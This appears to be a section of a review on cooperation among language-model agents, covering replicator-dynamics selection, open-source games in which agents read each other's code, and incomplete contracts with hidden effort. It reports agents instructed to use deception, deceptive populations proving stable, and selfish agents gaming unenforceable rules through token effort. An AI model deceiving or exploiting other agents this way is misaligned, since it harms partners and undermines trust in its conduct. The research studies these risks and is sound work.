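Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and lowered the average. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same selection rule raised the average almost to the maximum. For instance, under mediation, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a good mediator. This lowered their payoffs, so their shares shrank and the remaining models cooperated more reliably. In the public goods game, repetition recovered only a third of the possible gain when the models had equal shares of the population, but nearly all of it after selection.

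A model's payoff in the initial mix did not always predict its success. In one run of the public good with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff when all the models had equal shares at the start, but finished second from last.

Reputation worked much less well than it can in theory. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record, so cooperating did not bring the reward that the calculation with q assumes. Telling the models about a partner's past partners as well made the results slightly worse. Tewolde and colleagues did not run replicator dynamics for reputation, because partners changed every round and there was no separate payoff for each match-up.

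The replicator results are calculations from measured games, with three repetitions of each combination and no new variants. A model trained to exploit a particular mechanism might do better than any of the six. The starting point could also matter. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium if repeated play is likely enough to continue and, for reputation, if the records are full enough. But they note that universal defection remains an equilibrium. A population that began with mostly defectors might therefore stay that way, as in the example with the 12.5 per cent threshold.

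### Agents that read each other's code

Agents can also make cooperation conditional by inspecting each other before they act. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that receives the opponent's code as input. A simple program for the donation game might cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player can gain by changing its program, because the opponent's program would then defect. This requires no past record or outside enforcer.

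In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could use this openness. They first asked models to predict from a program's code whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84 per cent of the time even when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code.

They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs, read their opponents' previous programs and rewrite their own over ten stages. Of the three variants, one was told simply to maximise its payoff, another to do so without deception or exploitation, and the third to use deception where it helped. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for any coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes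 one.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner entered the average payoffs for each pairing into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

Open code therefore did not guarantee that cooperative agents would survive, and it may not explain their success in the prisoner's dilemma. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that simple reciprocal strategies helped the cooperative agents. Repeated play may explain much of their success. The study covers only two-player games and assumes that every agent sees the code its opponent actually runs.

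### What the rules leave out

Rules can reward or punish only what someone can check. Suppose that in the donation game a member can also give token help, which lowers the giver's payoff by 0.1 and raises the partner's by 0.5. A contract fines members 2 for giving no help, but those enforcing it cannot tell token help from full help. Token helpers then have a payoff advantage of 0.9 over full helpers and 1.9 over defectors. If the population starts with full helpers, token helpers take over and the mean payoff falls from 2 to 0.4, while recorded compliance stays at 100 per cent.

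*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas et al., ICML 2026) gives a general version of this problem. It calls a contract incomplete when the contract must apply the same rule to situations that call for different actions. The paper proves that if every rule the designer could choose leaves some chance of a situation where no best outcome is a Nash equilibrium, then self-interested agents fall short of the best possible welfare on average under any of these rules.

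The proof relies mainly on the assumption that, in some situations, no best outcome is an equilibrium. The loss in those situations then follows almost at once. It is harder to determine how often real contracts meet this assumption. Huang, Tharas and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when contracts can cover everything relevant, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they regard such contracts as unrealistic.

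In their experiments, five language models played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player chose whether to cooperate and how much hidden effort to make, which no contract could enforce. Under enforced contracts, agents with selfish instructions cooperated 82 per cent of the time but achieved only about 40 per cent of the possible welfare. Without the hidden choice of effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents shrank from 60 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 16.

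A designer can also measure the right thing but set a bad rule. In a fishing game by the same team, agents wrote enforceable limits on their catch, often far below what the lake could sustain. Enforced contracts did not increase the total catch compared with no contract, and the agents renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds when their contract was inefficient.

A fine on the wrong measure can do more harm than no fine, because it changes which variants selection favours. The charge for tokens in the arithmetic market had this effect. Before relying on a fine, a developer can measure how the objective varies with the penalised behaviour, and repeat the measurement as the variants' shares change.

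Huang, Tharas and colleagues propose prosocial agents as the remedy for incomplete contracts. Such an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of all players. In the donation game, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 2, so the agent cooperates if λ exceeds one half. Agents instructed to maximise the group's payoff achieved over 99 per cent of the possible welfare in the hidden-effort game, even without a contract.

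Those experiments did not include selection between variants. If developers copy agents according to each agent's own payoff, λ changes how an agent behaves but not how its success is measured, and a prosocial agent in the donation game still earns 1 less than a defector. The paper warns that a single selfish agent can exploit a prosocial group, and suggests that agents might check each other's code for prosociality before cooperating. Of the five models, only GPT-4o clearly had a λ above zero without special instructions, and it was one of the models that selection removed in CoopEval when there was no mechanism.
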